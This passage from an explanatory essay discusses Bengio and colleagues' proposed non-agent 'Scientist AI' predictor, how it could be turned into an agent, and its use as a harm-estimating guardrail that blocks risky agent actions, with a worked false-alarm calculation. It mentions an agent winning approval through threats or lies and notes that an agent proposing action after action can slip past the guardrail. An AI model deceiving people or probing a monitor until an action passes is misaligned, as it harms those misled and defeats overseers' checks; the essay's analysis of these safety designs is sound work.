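If the values did last, they would make the agent only a little less effective wherever an honest route exists. In the example of the software fix, the chance of success falls from 95 to 70 per cent. When the maintainer has good reasons to refuse, the agent will usually fail and have to tell the woman so, but she had no right to his approval. The values would reduce the agent's effectiveness more in work where people routinely mislead each other, such as hard bargaining, and a customer there may prefer a competitor's less scrupulous agent.

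### A predictor without goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building an AI system that isn't an agent, which they call Scientist AI. One part of it generates theories that explain the available data and estimates how probable each theory is. The other part uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Developers would train the system to explain what it observes, not to please people or bring about particular outcomes.

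The woman with the crashing program could ask such a system what causes the crash, whether a certain change would fix it, and how likely the maintainer is to accept the change. The system might well be able to predict that a threat would work, but it would have no reason to make one. As with Drexler's separate services, people would have to combine the answers and act on them, so she would have to write to the maintainer herself. Scientists might not mind this, since they often want an explanation or a promising hypothesis, but a system that only predicts is nearly useless for booking a gym class.

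The difference between predicting and planning can be small in practice. The woman could ask which message would be most likely to win the maintainer over, and the most effective message might contain a lie. The system would then have found a harmful means for her, although she would read it before sending it. Somebody could also turn the predictor into an agent with very little programming, by connecting it to tools and having it repeatedly choose the next step. The worry raised on Arbital that hard training might produce something that pursues goals also applies to training for good predictions. The 2025 proposal gives reasons to expect that this can be avoided, but a large working system would be better evidence.

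Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the predictor as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and the guardrail blocks it if the estimate is too high. This would keep much of the agent's usefulness. But an agent that proposes one action after another until one gets through will tend to find an action whose harm the predictor underestimates.

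False alarms are the other problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and that the guardrail blocks 99 per cent of harmful actions and 2 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it lets one harmful action through and blocks the other 99, along with 1,998 harmless ones. The agent must either do without the blocked actions or wait for a person to review them, and the reviewer would see about twenty harmless actions for every harmful one.
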